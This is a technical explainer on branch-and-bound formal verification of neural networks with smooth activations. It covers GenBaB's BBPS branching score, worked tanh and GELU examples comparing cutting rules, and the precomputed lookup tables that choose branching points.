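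The limit matters because every new bound also makes Marabou's problem harder. In a small trial where the limit grew by half each round, Wu and colleagues solved all ten digit problems with a starting limit of 10, eight with 30 and seven with 50. They solved nine of ten colour-image problems with each starting limit. They also tried giving every sigmoid a fine piecewise-linear bound from the start, which was much slower than refining on demand.

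In the main experiments, the method proved robustness to larger perturbations than Marabou could with fixed sigmoid lines. For one pair of digit networks, the average provable perturbation rose from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. Wu and colleagues also started from PRIMA, a tighter relaxation that bounds groups of neurons together, on four sigmoid classifiers with 99 images each. PRIMA alone verified 230 of the 396 images, and refinement raised the total to 299. More than half of the gain came from one network with nine layers of 100 neurons, where the count rose from 57 to 96.

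## How can the gain from splitting a smooth neuron be estimated?

VeriNet's score measures how much error a neuron currently contributes. The BaBSR baseline estimates what a split would change, but keeps only the constants. GenBaB's own score, which Shi and colleagues call Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS), also estimates the change and keeps the linear terms. For each part of a candidate split, BBPS estimates the verified bound the verifier would get if it made the split.

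Computing those bounds directly would be especially slow here because each can take many rounds. Shi, Jin and colleagues' *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, an earlier draft of the same work, adjusts the relaxation lines for up to 50 rounds in every subproblem.

### The algorithm

Before it splits anything, the verifier bounds the whole network once. To find the pre-activation interval of a neuron, it carries linear bounds on the neuron's input z back to the input of the network:

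L·x + λ ≤ z ≤ U·x + μ for every x in C.

L and U hold one coefficient for each input value, and λ and μ are constants. A verifier normally uses these expressions only to compute l and u, but for BBPS it also stores them. This takes about three million coefficients for a layer of 500 neurons and a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values.

GenBaB looks up a branching point p for each candidate neuron in a table that it computes beforehand. It then scores the split as follows:

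1. Draw new relaxation lines for the activation on [l, p] and on [p, u].
2. Start from the linear bound on h that the verifier already has at the activation's output, and substitute the new lines. For part k of the split (k is 1 or 2), this gives

   h(x) ≥ aₖz + cₖ ≥ Vₖ,

   where aₖ is the coefficient of the neuron's input, cₖ is a constant, and Vₖ is the verified bound that full propagation would reach.
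3. Replace z with its stored bounds, using the lower one if aₖ is positive and the upper one if it is negative:

   aₖz + cₖ ≥ (aₖ⁺L + aₖ⁻U)·x + aₖ⁺λ + aₖ⁻μ + cₖ,

   where aₖ⁺ = max(aₖ, 0) and aₖ⁻ = min(aₖ, 0).
4. Concretize the right-hand side over the allowed inputs. The result is the estimate for part k.

Step 3 is the shortcut. It goes from the neuron to the network's input in one substitution, however many layers lie between them.

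Suppose there are two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the stored bounds are

0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.1 ≤ z ≤ 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.2.

These give the neuron the interval [−0.8, 1]. If step 2 produces −1.5z + 0.4 for one part, the coefficient is negative, so step 3 uses the upper bound and gives −0.9x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1. The estimate is the lowest value of this expression, −1.1.

Putting z = 1 into −1.5z + 0.4 gives the same number. For one neuron on its own, steps 3 and 4 are always equivalent to evaluating aₖz + cₖ at one end of the interval from the first pass, l if aₖ is positive and u if it is negative. BBPS therefore compares the old and new lines at the end of the interval where aₖz + cₖ is smallest, while the BaBSR baseline compares them at z = b, where b is the bias.

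Storing the full expressions matters only when the verifier adds the terms of several neurons before concretizing, because terms in the same input can then cancel. The published equation shows only the split neuron's linear term. Shi and colleagues describe cₖ as a constant accumulated over all the neurons but don't explain how the linear terms of the other neurons in the layer enter the estimate. If the verifier dropped those terms or concretized each one separately, the estimate would miss cancellations like the one between the tiny network's two neurons.

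### From two estimates to one score

A ranking needs one number per neuron, and the published paper doesn't give a rule for combining the two estimates. The draft does state what the choice should achieve. Shi and colleagues want the neuron whose worse part has the highest verified bound:

choose the neuron that maximizes min(V₁, V₂).

The natural score is therefore the smaller of the two estimates, although this is not explicit in either version. BaBSR applies the same principle to estimated gains. Ranking by estimated bounds or by estimated gains gives the same order, because every candidate starts from the same parent bound.

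### Why the other intervals stay fixed

Like the BaBSR baseline, BBPS can reuse the parent's bound at the activation's output because GenBaB changes only the split neuron's interval. If the verifier also recomputed the intervals of later neurons, their bounding lines would change too, and it would have to propagate the bound back from h again for each candidate.

Fixed intervals also reduce the work in each subproblem, which needs only a bound on h. Shi and colleagues report that computing this bound takes no more memory, up to a constant factor, than running the network once. auto_LiRPA, the bounding library behind the draft's implementation, also keeps these intervals fixed by default. According to its *Bound Options*, it optimizes only the last layer's bounds unless the user changes a setting.

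The drawback is that some splits achieve much less. In the tiny network with two tanh neurons, cutting the first neuron at zero raised the bound from −0.32 to −0.04 on both parts, but only because the verifier also shortened the second neuron's interval. If that interval stays at [−4, 4], the best possible lines still give −0.04 on the lower part, but the upper part stays at −0.32. The second neuron's upper line must cover inputs up to 4, even though that neuron's input can no longer exceed zero. The verifier must split the second neuron as well to get the improvement.

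Scoring takes little time compared with bounding the new subproblems, which Shi and colleagues note still takes most of the running time. Scoring each part requires one new pair of lines, one substitution through the activation and one through the stored bounds.

### A comparison on one neuron

The difference between keeping and dropping the linear term already shows in a network with a single neuron:

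h(x) = tanh(x), with x between −1 and 3.

Here the bias is zero, and z is x itself, so the stored bounds are exact. The coefficient of the activation is positive, so only the lower line matters. The table uses the least-area lines of Henriksen and Lomuscio and cuts the interval at 1. The last column gives the true minimum of tanh on each interval.

| Interval | Lower line | Constant only | Lowest value over [−1, 3] | True minimum |
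|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3], before the split | 0.439z − 0.323 | −0.323 | −0.762 | −0.762 |
| [−1, 1], left part | 0.816z − 0.055 | −0.055 | −0.871 | −0.762 |
| [1, 3], right part | 0.117z + 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.528 | 0.762 |

Judged by the constants, the split gains 0.268 on the left and 0.968 on the right. The smaller gain would make this neuron look like a reasonable choice. BBPS instead uses the lowest values over the input range. By that measure, the right part gains 1.290, but the left part loses 0.109. The original bound was already within 0.001 of the true minimum, so no split could have helped the left part by more than that.

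Comparing only the constants can also miss a real gain. If x ranges over [−4, 4] and the cut is at zero, the lower line changes from 0.353z − 0.412 to 0.071z − 0.823 on the left and 0.250z on the right. On the left, the line's lowest value rises from −1.824 to −1.105, a gain of 0.72, even though its constant falls by 0.41.

Both neurons can be combined in one network, h(x) = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), with x₁ in [−1, 3] and x₂ in [−4, 4]. When the neurons are ranked by the smaller gain, the first ranks higher with the constants, although splitting it is useless, and the second ranks higher with BBPS.

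VeriNet's score would be zero for both neurons. The score for h(x) > 0 counts only negative entries in the output row, and each neuron's entry is positive because the neuron reaches the output with a positive weight. The matrix does not separately record how far a lower line is from the curve.

Dropping the linear term seems to matter less for ReLU networks. When Shi and colleagues compared the two scores on a convolutional ReLU network with 1,000 photographs, BBPS verified 46.0% of them and BaBSR 45.6%. Both methods verified 46.2% with the backup score added, but that score isn't available for smooth activations. On most of the smooth networks they tested, BBPS verified clearly more properties than the baseline.

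### When a split makes the bound worse

A shorter interval can give a worse bound. The left part contains fewer inputs than the parent, so its true minimum cannot be lower than the parent's, but the bound falls because the verifier replaces a line that happened to suit the problem with one that doesn't.

A least-area line keeps the total gap over the interval small, but the verified bound depends on the gap at the worst input, which here is x = −1. Before the split, on [−1, 3], the lower line touches the curve at about −0.97, so there is almost no gap at −1. After the split, the lower line on [−1, 1] touches the curve at −0.46, and the gap at −1 grows to 0.109. The split still greatly reduces the area between the lower line and the curve, from 0.65 to 0.11 over [−1, 1].

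**Optimizing the line** fixes this. On [−1, 1], the tangent at any point from −1 to −0.46 is a valid lower line. If the verifier moves the point of contact to −1, the line becomes 0.420z − 0.342 and its lowest value is −0.762, the true minimum. GenBaB's verifier adjusts points of contact this way when it bounds a subproblem. The left part then does no worse than the parent, but not noticeably better.

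**Keeping the old bound** is even simpler. Any bound that holds for the parent also holds for both parts, so the verifier can compare the new bound with the parent's and keep the higher one. It can also keep the parent's line, which is still valid on the shorter interval. By default, auto_LiRPA saves the best result among the rounds of one optimization. This setting prevents a later round from undoing an earlier one, but it does not compare the result with the parent's bound.

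The published description of BBPS has no such floor. As described, BBPS would score the left part at −0.871, even though the verifier could easily get −0.762. Raising every estimate to at least the parent's bound would correct this with little computation, but it would also give all splits with a useless part the same score.

Fixed lines can cause a similar problem with ReLU, for a different reason. For h(x) = max(0, x) on [−1, 2], the lower line 2z/3 gives a bound of −0.67. After a cut at zero, the line on the right part is z, which is exact there, but over the whole input range it gives a worse bound of −1. This loss comes from inputs below zero, which are outside the right part, so the split constraint z ≥ 0 raises the bound to 0. In the tanh example, the constraint z ≤ 1 does not help because the worst input, −1, is in the left part.

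### What the estimate leaves out

BBPS ignores the split constraint. When GenBaB actually bounds the parts, it adds a term to the linear bound on h:

β(z − p) on the left part, and β(p − z) on the right part, with β ≥ 0.

Neither term can be positive on its own part, so the result is still a valid lower bound. On the right part of the tanh example, the line becomes 0.117z + 0.645 + β(1 − z). With β = 0.117, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.762, the true minimum on that part. BBPS gives 0.528 because it evaluates the line at −1, outside the interval on which the line bounds tanh. Including inputs outside the interval can only lower the BBPS estimate. The BaBSR baseline may also evaluate lines outside their intervals, but its estimate can then be too high or too low.

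These multipliers clearly matter for the bounds. In the draft, Shi and colleagues tested twelve networks with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU activations, on 100 difficult properties each, and cut intervals into three parts instead of two. They verified 519 properties in total with the multipliers and 456 without them. They used BBPS in both cases, so we can't tell from this result whether a score that included the constraint would choose better splits.

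The estimate also leaves out any gain from adjusting the lines after the split. In the tanh example, this adjustment raises the bound on the left part by 0.109. The effect could be larger in a large network, because the verifier can adjust the lines of every neuron to suit the new subproblem, not only those of the split neuron.

Third, the estimate omits how splitting one neuron tightens the intervals of others. This doesn't matter for GenBaB, because its verifier doesn't tighten them either. A verifier that recomputes intervals after each split would need an estimate that includes something like DeepSplit's indirect effect.

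The stored bounds also get out of date. They come from the first pass, before any split, and remain valid in every subproblem. But deep in the search the verifier may have split many earlier neurons, and the stored bounds on z do not reflect those splits. For example, if the verifier has already restricted a neuron from [−1, 3] to [1, 3], the stored bounds still allow that neuron to be −1 when the verifier scores the next cut.

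All of these omissions make the estimate too low. BBPS uses the estimate only to rank neurons, so the ranking can be wrong if the error differs between them. In the tanh example, the estimate is 0.109 too low on the left and 0.234 too low on the right, and the error can vary just as much between neurons. BBPS may therefore pass over a neuron whose initial lines are poor but easy to improve.

### When one node feeds several operations

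In a simple network, each neuron's input goes into one activation, but other architectures can use the same value in several operations. For example, an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, carries a memory value from step to step. That value enters a tanh, and the next step also multiplies it by another quantity, so splitting its range changes the relaxation of both operations.

GenBaB chooses which node to split, where a node is a set of values that some nonlinear operation takes as input. It doesn't choose by operation because operations can share an input. If a tanh and a multiplication do, splitting that input for the tanh also affects the multiplication, and a score for the tanh alone would miss that effect.

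To score such a split, the verifier redoes the relaxation of every operation that uses the node, carries each one back to the node, and adds up the coefficients and constants before substituting the stored bounds. Substituting the bounds for each operation separately can give a looser bound. Suppose that for one part, with z between −1 and 1, the first operation contributes 0.8z − 0.1 to the bound and the second contributes −0.5z + 0.2. Their sum is 0.3z + 0.1, with a lowest value of −0.2. Taking the lowest value of each separately would give −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2, because the first is lowest at z = −1 and the second at z = 1, and z cannot take both values at once.

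Multiplication has a further complication, because it takes two inputs. If y is at least y₀ and z is at least l, one valid lower bound on the product is

zy ≥ y₀z + ly − ly₀.

The coefficient of y is l, the lower end of the interval of z. Splitting that interval at p changes the coefficient from l to p on the right part, even though the range of y stays the same. A score based only on the linear term in z would omit this change, so the estimate must also use the stored bounds on y.

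## Is it better to cut at the midpoint, at zero or at the inflection point?

BBPS needs a branching point before it can score a split. The simplest way to choose one is a fixed rule, such as always cutting at the midpoint of the interval, at zero, or at the inflection point, where the curve changes between convex and concave. Comparing these rules requires a measure of how good a cut is.

### The gap area

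Shi and colleagues measure the area between the two lines of the linear relaxation and add it up over both parts. Suppose the verifier cuts [l, u] at p, and draws an upper line U₁ and a lower line L₁ on the left part and U₂ and L₂ on the right. The gap area is

P(p) = ∫ from l to p of (U₁ − L₁) dz + ∫ from p to u of (U₂ − L₂) dz.

A smaller area means a tighter relaxation. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses the same measure.

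The integrals are easy to work out. The distance between two straight lines is a linear function of z, so its average over an interval is its value at the midpoint. For each part, therefore,

gap area = width × distance between the lines at the midpoint.

If the curve bends only one way on the interval, the least-area lines are the chord and the tangent at the midpoint m. The height of the chord at m is the average of the curve's two ends, which gives

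gap area = (u − l) · |σ(m) − (σ(l) + σ(u))/2|.

For tanh on [1, 3], this is 2 × (0.964 − 0.878) = 0.17. Only the first formula holds when the inflection point lies inside the interval. On [−1, 1], the least-area lines for tanh are 0.816z + 0.055 and 0.816z − 0.055. They are 0.109 apart at the midpoint, so the area is 0.22. Cutting [−1, 3] at 1 therefore reduces the gap area from 2.58 to 0.39.

With least-area lines, no cut can increase the gap area, because the old lines are still valid on both parts. But a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better verified bound. In the earlier example with h(x) = tanh(x), the cut of [−1, 3] at 1 could not usefully improve the bound on the left part, although it is almost the best cut by area. The gap area is still a reasonable way to compare rules that can't use information about the rest of the network.

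### The case for each rule

The midpoint is the natural choice when the curvature is roughly constant. On a short interval of width w, the two lines are about |σ″|w²/8 apart, so the gap area is about |σ″|w³/8. If a cut produces parts of widths a and b, the remaining area is proportional to a³ + b³, which is smallest when a and b are equal. Cutting at the midpoint leaves 25% of the original area, compared with 44% for a cut a quarter of the way along. The midpoint rule also works on every interval, so the verifier can apply it again to each part.

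Halving the interval does not necessarily halve the set of inputs, though. *BernBRS* (2026), which covers networks with polynomial activations, points out that almost all inputs produce values within a few standard deviations of a neuron's mean, while the interval has to cover the most extreme combination of inputs. If a neuron adds up 100 independent, evenly spread inputs with equal weights, its interval is about 35 standard deviations wide. Unless the midpoint falls among the common values, one half contains nearly all the inputs. *BernBRS* instead separates a central interval, four standard deviations either side of the mean, from the two tails. The verifier still has to prove the property on the tails, however few inputs they contain.

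Splitting at zero comes from ReLU, where zero is the only point that makes both parts exact. Lin and Hong also split tanh neurons at zero in their experiments on plain recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They increased the perturbation until bound propagation without splitting failed, then tested whether splitting could rescue the proof. On image sequences of 8 steps, with 16 hidden neurons, splitting rescued 35 of 50 tanh proofs and 24 of 43 ReLU proofs. With 12 steps and 128 hidden neurons, it rescued 11 of 50 tanh proofs and 22 of 50 ReLU proofs. Lin and Hong say ReLU does better in wider networks because a split makes a ReLU neuron exact but a tanh neuron only tighter.

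Cutting tanh at zero can help, but these results don't show that zero is the best place. Lin and Hong say that the tightest cut for tanh and sigmoid depends on where the interval lies. For LSTMs, they instead cut at the point that gives the smallest gap area, which made 38 of 49 failed proofs succeed on an LSTM with 2 steps and 8 hidden neurons. They do not run both rules on the same network, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

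A zero rule also limits how often a neuron can be split. Neither part crosses zero after the cut, and Lin and Hong consider only neurons that do, so their verifier can split each tanh neuron only once. Any error left on the two parts remains unless splits of other neurons shorten the interval. Splitting the same neuron again requires another rule.

Cutting at the inflection point makes the bounds simpler to compute because it leaves one convex part and one concave part. The best bounding lines for each part are a chord and the tangent at the midpoint, so the verifier does not have to search for a tangent that passes through one end of the curve. This probably saves little computation, however, because VeriNet approximates that tangent in a preset number of steps, each of which only evaluates a formula.

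### Where the inflection points are

A curve is convex where its second derivative is positive and concave where it is negative. For sigmoid, De Palma and colleagues give

σ″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)).

The first two factors are always positive, so the sign changes only where σ(z) = 1/2, which is at z = 0. Tanh also has its only inflection point at zero, so for both activations, cutting at zero is the same as cutting at the inflection point.

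They are different rules for GELU, which is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Write φ for the density, the familiar bell curve. Since φ′(z) = −zφ(z), differentiating twice gives

GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + zφ(z)

GELU″(z) = (2 − z²)φ(z).

GELU's second derivative is zero at z = ±√2, or about ±1.41. The function is convex between these points and concave outside them. Zero is the midpoint of the convex interval.

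These formulas also show a weakness in the argument for cutting at inflection points. The second derivative is zero there, so the curve is locally almost straight, and a linear relaxation works best on a straight stretch. Tanh bends most sharply at about ±0.66. GELU bends most sharply at zero, where its second derivative is 0.80, and beyond its inflection points the second derivative stays within 0.11 of zero.

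### Tanh and sigmoid

The table gives the gap area for four intervals, using Henriksen and Lomuscio's least-area lines throughout. It includes VeriNet's branching rule, which cuts where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends. Brackets show where each rule cuts.

| Tanh on | Not split | Zero | Midpoint | VeriNet's rule | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.22 | 0.163 | 0.163 (0) | 0.163 (0) | 0.151 (about ±0.6) |
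| [−1, 3] | 2.58 | 1.30 | 0.39 (1) | 1.14 (0.12) | 0.39 (about 1.05) |
| [−1, 5] | 5.07 | 2.51 | 1.16 (2) | 2.20 (0.12) | 0.61 (about 1.2) |
| [−1, 10] | 9.69 | 5.08 | 4.52 (4.5) | 4.45 (0.12) | 0.93 (about 1.5) |

The same areas hold for sigmoid if the intervals and cutting points are doubled, because sigmoid is tanh stretched to twice the width and squeezed to half the height, which leaves areas unchanged. For example, sigmoid on [−2, 6] has a gap area of 2.58 before the split and 0.39 after a cut at 2.

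Splitting at zero does badly on the three longer intervals. On [−1, 3] it leaves an area of 0.08 on the left part and 1.22 on the right. The right part is concave throughout, which is the argument for splitting at the inflection point, but it is three units wide. It contains both the sharp bend near 0.66 and the flat tail, and no straight line fits both. For a large upper end u, the area on [0, u] is close to u/2, so it grows as the tail gets longer.

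VeriNet's rule has nearly the same problem. Tanh is within 0.005 of its maximum at z = 3, so moving the upper end from 3 to 10 hardly changes the output range. The rule therefore cuts at 0.12 throughout that range, which is too close to zero to separate the curved part of the function from its flat tail.

The midpoint is almost exactly the best place to cut on [−1, 3], but it leaves about twice the smallest possible area on [−1, 5] and nearly five times the smallest possible area on [−1, 10]. As the upper end moves from 3 to 10, the best point moves only from about 1.05 to 1.5, because it stays just after the bend, where it cuts off the flat tail. The midpoint moves from 1 to 4.5, far into the tail. The left part then still contains the whole bend and a long flat stretch, so the cut removes only about half of the area.

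However, two midpoint cuts can give a slightly smaller total area than the best single cut, though they produce three subproblems instead of two. If the verifier cuts [−1, 10] at 4.5 and then cuts the left part at its own midpoint, 1.75, the total area falls to 0.86.

The first row is more surprising, because on [−1, 1] a cut at 0.6 or −0.6 leaves about 7% less area than a cut at zero, which is the midpoint, the inflection point and where VeriNet's rule places the cut. Tanh is nearly straight around zero, so one pair of lines can cover the stretch from −1 to 0.6 fairly well, and a cut near one of the sharp bends removes more area. The difference is too small to matter much in practice, but it means an inflection point isn't always the best place to cut, even on a symmetric interval.

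±0.6 is not a good general rule either. On [−4, 4], zero is again the best point, and splitting there reduces the area from 6.60 to 3.71. A cut at 1 would leave 4.25, because most of the error on the left side would remain. When both ends of the interval are in flat tails, one cut cannot separate the steep middle from both tails.

### GELU

For GELU, the table compares zero, the midpoint and the inflection point at √2.

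| GELU on | Not split | Zero | Midpoint | √2 | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 8.98 | 0.71 | 0.71 (0) | 3.66 | 0.71 (0) |
| [−1, 5] | 3.25 | 0.58 | 1.72 (2) | 1.28 | 0.54 (about 0.1) |

On [−3, 3], cutting at zero removes 92% of the gap area, while cutting at √2 removes 59%. The cut at √2 separates [√2, 3], where GELU is nearly straight and the remaining gap area is 0.04, from [−3, √2], which still contains the whole bend and has a gap area of 3.62. By symmetry, a cut at −√2 leaves the same total.

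Cutting at both inflection points produces three parts, each purely convex or purely concave, but their total area is 1.77, two and a half times what a single cut at zero leaves. Nearly all of it, 1.69, is in the middle part, [−√2, √2]. GELU is convex there, but its slope goes from slightly negative to steeply positive, so its chord is 0.60 above the curve at zero.

Cutting GELU at zero on [−1, 5] leaves an area of 0.58, close to the minimum of 0.54. Cutting at the midpoint, 2, leaves three times as much as cutting at zero. For tanh on intervals like [−1, 3], by contrast, the midpoint was good and zero was poor. GELU is shaped like ReLU with a rounded corner, nearly flat on the left and sloping up in a nearly straight line on the right, so a rule designed for ReLU's corner works well as long as the interval is wide and crosses zero.

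A verifier that cuts GELU at zero needs another point for intervals such as [1, 3], which don't contain zero. That interval does contain the inflection point √2, but cutting there has no special advantage. Shi and colleagues use the inflection points when they draw bounding lines for GELU. An interval on one side of zero contains at most one inflection point, so they can treat the curve there much like an S-shaped activation. If the interval crosses zero, they use the chord as the upper line and a tangent as the lower one. The shape of the curve determines which lines are valid, but that doesn't mean the verifier should cut where the shape changes.

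### When the inflection point does help

The inflection point is more useful when the method can handle convex functions exactly. D'Ambrosio, Lee and Wächter (2009), in *An Algorithmic Framework for MINLP with Separable Non-convexity*, give the clearest example. They look for the best solution to problems in which some variables may have to be whole numbers and the non-convex terms each depend on one variable. Their method writes each constraint so that a function must stay below a limit, and replaces any non-convex function with a lower approximation. It works as follows:

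1. Find where the second derivative is zero, and cut there.
2. Keep the function itself on every convex piece.
3. On every concave piece, replace the function with its chord, which lies below it.
4. If the answer is not accurate enough, add more breakpoints on the concave pieces only.

One of their examples is 1 + (x − 1)³ on [0, 2], which has its inflection point at 1. On [1, 2] the function is convex and the approximation has no error, so that piece never needs another cut. This is the closest a smooth function comes to ReLU, where both halves are exact after a split at zero. On [0, 1] the function is concave, and the chord is up to 0.38 below it. Adding breakpoints at 1/3 and 2/3 reduces the largest error to 0.07.

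The benefit would be smaller for a neuron, because its output has to equal σ(z) and the verifier needs bounds on both sides. On a convex piece, the method could use the curve itself as the lower bound, but it would still need a chord as the upper bound. Bound propagation removes even this benefit because it requires both bounds to be straight lines, which leaves errors on both sides of a wide convex piece.

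Other methods cut at inflection points because their relaxation would otherwise be invalid. In *Sequence of Polyhedral Relaxations for Nonlinear Univariate Functions*, Sundar, Sanjeevi and Nagarajan (2020) enclose each piece of a curve in a triangle formed by its chord and the tangents at its two ends. The triangle is guaranteed to contain the piece only if the piece bends one way, so their method first cuts the curve wherever the curvature changes sign. *Relaxations of the Steady Optimal Gas Flow Problem for a Non-Ideal Gas* (2023) applies the same construction to gas flow in pipelines. *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* (2023) also starts from pieces that are convex or concave, and can tighten the enclosure by adding tangents to each piece.

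These initial cuts make the triangles valid, but not necessarily tight. Sundar and colleagues use a known limit on the vertical height of a triangle over a piece [a, b]:

height ≤ (b − a)·|f′(a) − f′(b)|/4.

A wide piece can therefore have a large error even if it is convex. For GELU on [−√2, √2], the slope changes by 1.26 over a width of 2.83, so the limit is 0.89, and the triangle reaches this height. To reduce the error, the method first cuts at the inflection points, then repeatedly cuts the piece with the largest limit at its midpoint.

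Starting at the inflection point can waste a cut if the relaxation does not need purely convex or concave pieces. For example, if a verifier with two straight lines per part followed this order of cutting for tanh on [−1, 5], it would cut first at zero. The limits would then be 0.15 on [−1, 0] and 1.25 on [0, 5], so the second cut would be at 2.5. With least-area lines, the total gap area after these two cuts would be 0.98. Two midpoint cuts, at 2 and then at 0.5, would leave 0.39, and a single cut near 1.2 would leave 0.61.

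Wu and colleagues also choose where to cut without using the shape of the curve. The two pieces of their bounds meet where the spurious counterexample lies, and the inflection point only helps determine how steep the pieces can be without crossing the curve.

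## How can good branching points be computed before verification starts?

None of the fixed rules works well on every interval, so GenBaB looks for the best point on each interval separately. It can do this before verification starts because the gap area depends only on the activation, how the verifier draws its bounding lines, and the interval's endpoints, not on the network's weights or the image.

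### Building and using the table

GenBaB stores the points in a lookup table, which it builds as follows:

1. Place a grid on the range from −5 to 5 and list every pair of grid values (l, u) with l below u.
2. For each pair, go through a series of candidate points p between l and u.
3. For each candidate, draw the relaxation lines on [l, p] and [p, u] and add up the gap area of the two parts.
4. Store the candidate with the smallest total.

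During the search, the verifier finds the pair in the table nearest to a neuron's interval and cuts at the stored point. If the table gives no valid point, it cuts at the midpoint instead. Shi and colleagues use a step of 0.01 for operations with one input and 0.1 for operations with two. They mention gradient descent as another way to find the best point, but trying the candidates one by one is practical with so few inputs.

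*Neural Network Verification with BaB for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, 2025), the conference version of the paper, gives the example of a sine activation on [−2, 3]. The midpoint is 0.5, and the optimized branching point is 1.52, close to the peak of the curve. When the upper and lower bounding lines are chosen to minimize the area between them, that area is 5.26 before the split, 2.85 after a split at the midpoint and 1.79 after a split at 1.52.

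A bad entry in the table can slow a proof down, but the proof stays valid because the two parts always cover the whole interval. Rounding the interval's ends to the nearest pair in the table does little harm. With a step of 0.01, rounding moves each end by at most 0.005, and the gap area changes slowly near its minimum. For tanh on [−1, 5], moving the cut from 1.2 to 1.3 changes the area by less than 1%.

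The endpoints of a very short interval may round to grid values with no other grid value between them, which leaves no candidate branching point to store. The verifier then uses the midpoint, which is nearly optimal because the curvature hardly changes over such a short interval.

### Time and memory

Shi and colleagues report how long it takes to build the table for each kind of model, on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card:

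| Model | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 49 |
| Tanh | 55 |
| GELU | 82 |
| Sine | 112 |
| Vision transformer | 746 |
| LSTM | 761 |

(A vision transformer is an image classifier that includes multiplications, divisions and exponentials as well as ReLUs.)

They call this time negligible because one table serves any number of properties. For a sigmoid network with 100 properties, it averages half a second per property, compared with a time limit of 300 seconds. But to verify a single property of an LSTM, computing the table would take two and a half times the search's time limit.

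Shi and colleagues build one table for each new model. For simple networks, even one table per model seems unnecessary because the gap area doesn't involve the weights, so two sigmoid networks could share a table.

The table takes up 4 MB for an operation with one input and 800 MB for one with two. For one input, a step of 0.01 gives 1,001 grid values, so a table of all pairs has about a million entries, which take up 4 MB at four bytes each. An operation with two inputs has two intervals with four ends in total, so even the coarser step of 0.1 gives 101⁴, or about 104 million, combinations. Storing one branching point per input for each combination would take about 830 MB.

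An operation with three inputs would have about a trillion combinations at the same grid spacing, so its table would need several terabytes. Shi and colleagues suggest using a coarser grid, which makes the branching points slightly worse, or training a small neural network to reproduce the table. If the network predicted a point outside the interval, the verifier could move it back inside.

### Products and shared inputs

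For a product xy, the two bounding lines become planes over a rectangle, and the gap area becomes the volume between them. GenBaB computes it with a double integral. If x has an interval of width v and y has one of width w, the planes that minimize this volume leave

volume = v²w²/2.

Cutting the interval of x into parts of widths a and b leaves a volume of (a² + b²)w²/2. This is smallest when a and b are equal, so the best cut is always at the midpoint, where it removes half of the volume. A plain product therefore doesn't need a table by this criterion.

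The table becomes useful when the same value also feeds another operation. GenBaB then adds the gap measures of all the operations and chooses the point with the smallest sum. In an LSTM, for example, the memory value c goes into both a tanh and a product with a "forget gate" f, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the memory to keep. Suppose c lies in [−1, 5]. The best point is about 1.2 for the tanh alone and 2 for the product alone. If f can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the sum is smallest at about 1.6. If f is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the product's volume shrinks and the best point drops to about 1.3.

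This sum is somewhat arbitrary, because it adds an area to a volume. It also ignores how much each operation affects the output. If the tanh has a coefficient near zero in the bound on h, the verifier should choose the cut for the product alone, but the table gives the same point whatever the coefficient is.

### Intervals outside the grid

Pre-activation intervals can extend beyond [−5, 5], especially in deep layers where the bounds are loose. Shi and colleagues don't describe this case separately, so the result depends on how the program applies the two lookup rules.

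For tanh on [−1, 10], the nearest pair in the table is [−1, 5], with a stored point of about 1.2. Cutting there leaves a gap area of 1.04, close to the minimum of 0.93. If the program treats the interval as missing from the table, it cuts at the midpoint, 4.5, and leaves a gap area of 4.52. Using the nearest pair works better because tanh is almost flat beyond 5. It should also work well for sigmoid and GELU, which are nearly straight outside the grid.

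An interval such as [6, 10] lies entirely outside the grid. The nearest grid value to both endpoints is 5, which leaves no point between them to split at, so the midpoint is used instead. For tanh this hardly matters, because there is almost no error left for a split to remove.

Sine is different because it never flattens out. On [4, 12], the nearest pair is [4, 5], so the stored point must lie between 4 and 5. This is a valid place to split, but it leaves more than a full period in the right part. Since sine repeats every 2π, a program could avoid some of these cases by shifting the interval towards zero by a multiple of 2π before the lookup. For example, [6, 10] would become roughly [−0.28, 3.72], which is inside the grid.

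### What the gap area overlooks

The table gives the point with the smallest gap area. COIN-OR's global optimization solver Couenne also offers this criterion, though not as its default. Shi and colleagues justify the criterion by saying that a tighter relaxation can often lead to a tighter verified bound. However, the point with the smallest gap area may not give the best bound, for three reasons.

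**Only one of the two lines matters.** The verified bound uses either a neuron's lower line or its upper line, depending on the sign of the coefficient, but the gap area counts both. For tanh on [−1, 1], cuts at 0.6 and −0.6 leave the same gap area, 0.151, so the criterion can't choose between them. The picture changes when the area is divided at the curve:

| Cut at | Area between lower line and curve | Area between curve and upper line |
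|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.092 | 0.059 |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.6 | 0.059 | 0.092 |

With a positive coefficient, cutting at 0.6 leaves about a third less of the relevant error than cutting at −0.6. If the table stores −0.6, cutting at zero would be better, even though it gives a larger total area.

The effect is weaker on wide intervals. On [−4, 4], zero is the best point for both lines together. The best point for the lower line alone is about 0.45. Splitting there makes the area between the lower line and the curve 10% smaller than splitting at zero.

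A simple remedy would be to store two points for each interval, one for each sign of the coefficient. The verifier already has this coefficient from the parent's bound when it chooses a cut, although the sign may change when it adjusts the lines of later neurons. Equal weights make more sense if the verifier recomputes the intervals of later neurons after each split, because it then needs upper and lower bounds on those neurons and may use both lines.

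**The location of the worst input matters.** The gap area adds up the error over the whole interval, but a proof fails because of the error at particular inputs. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) illustrates this with two ReLU neurons that have equal output weights. Neuron A has the interval [−2, 18] and neuron B has [−4, 4]. With least-area lines, their gap areas are 20 and 16, so A looks worse. But suppose the proof fails at an input where A receives 8 and B receives 0. There, A's upper line is 1 above the ReLU and B's is 2 above it, so splitting B would remove twice as much error.

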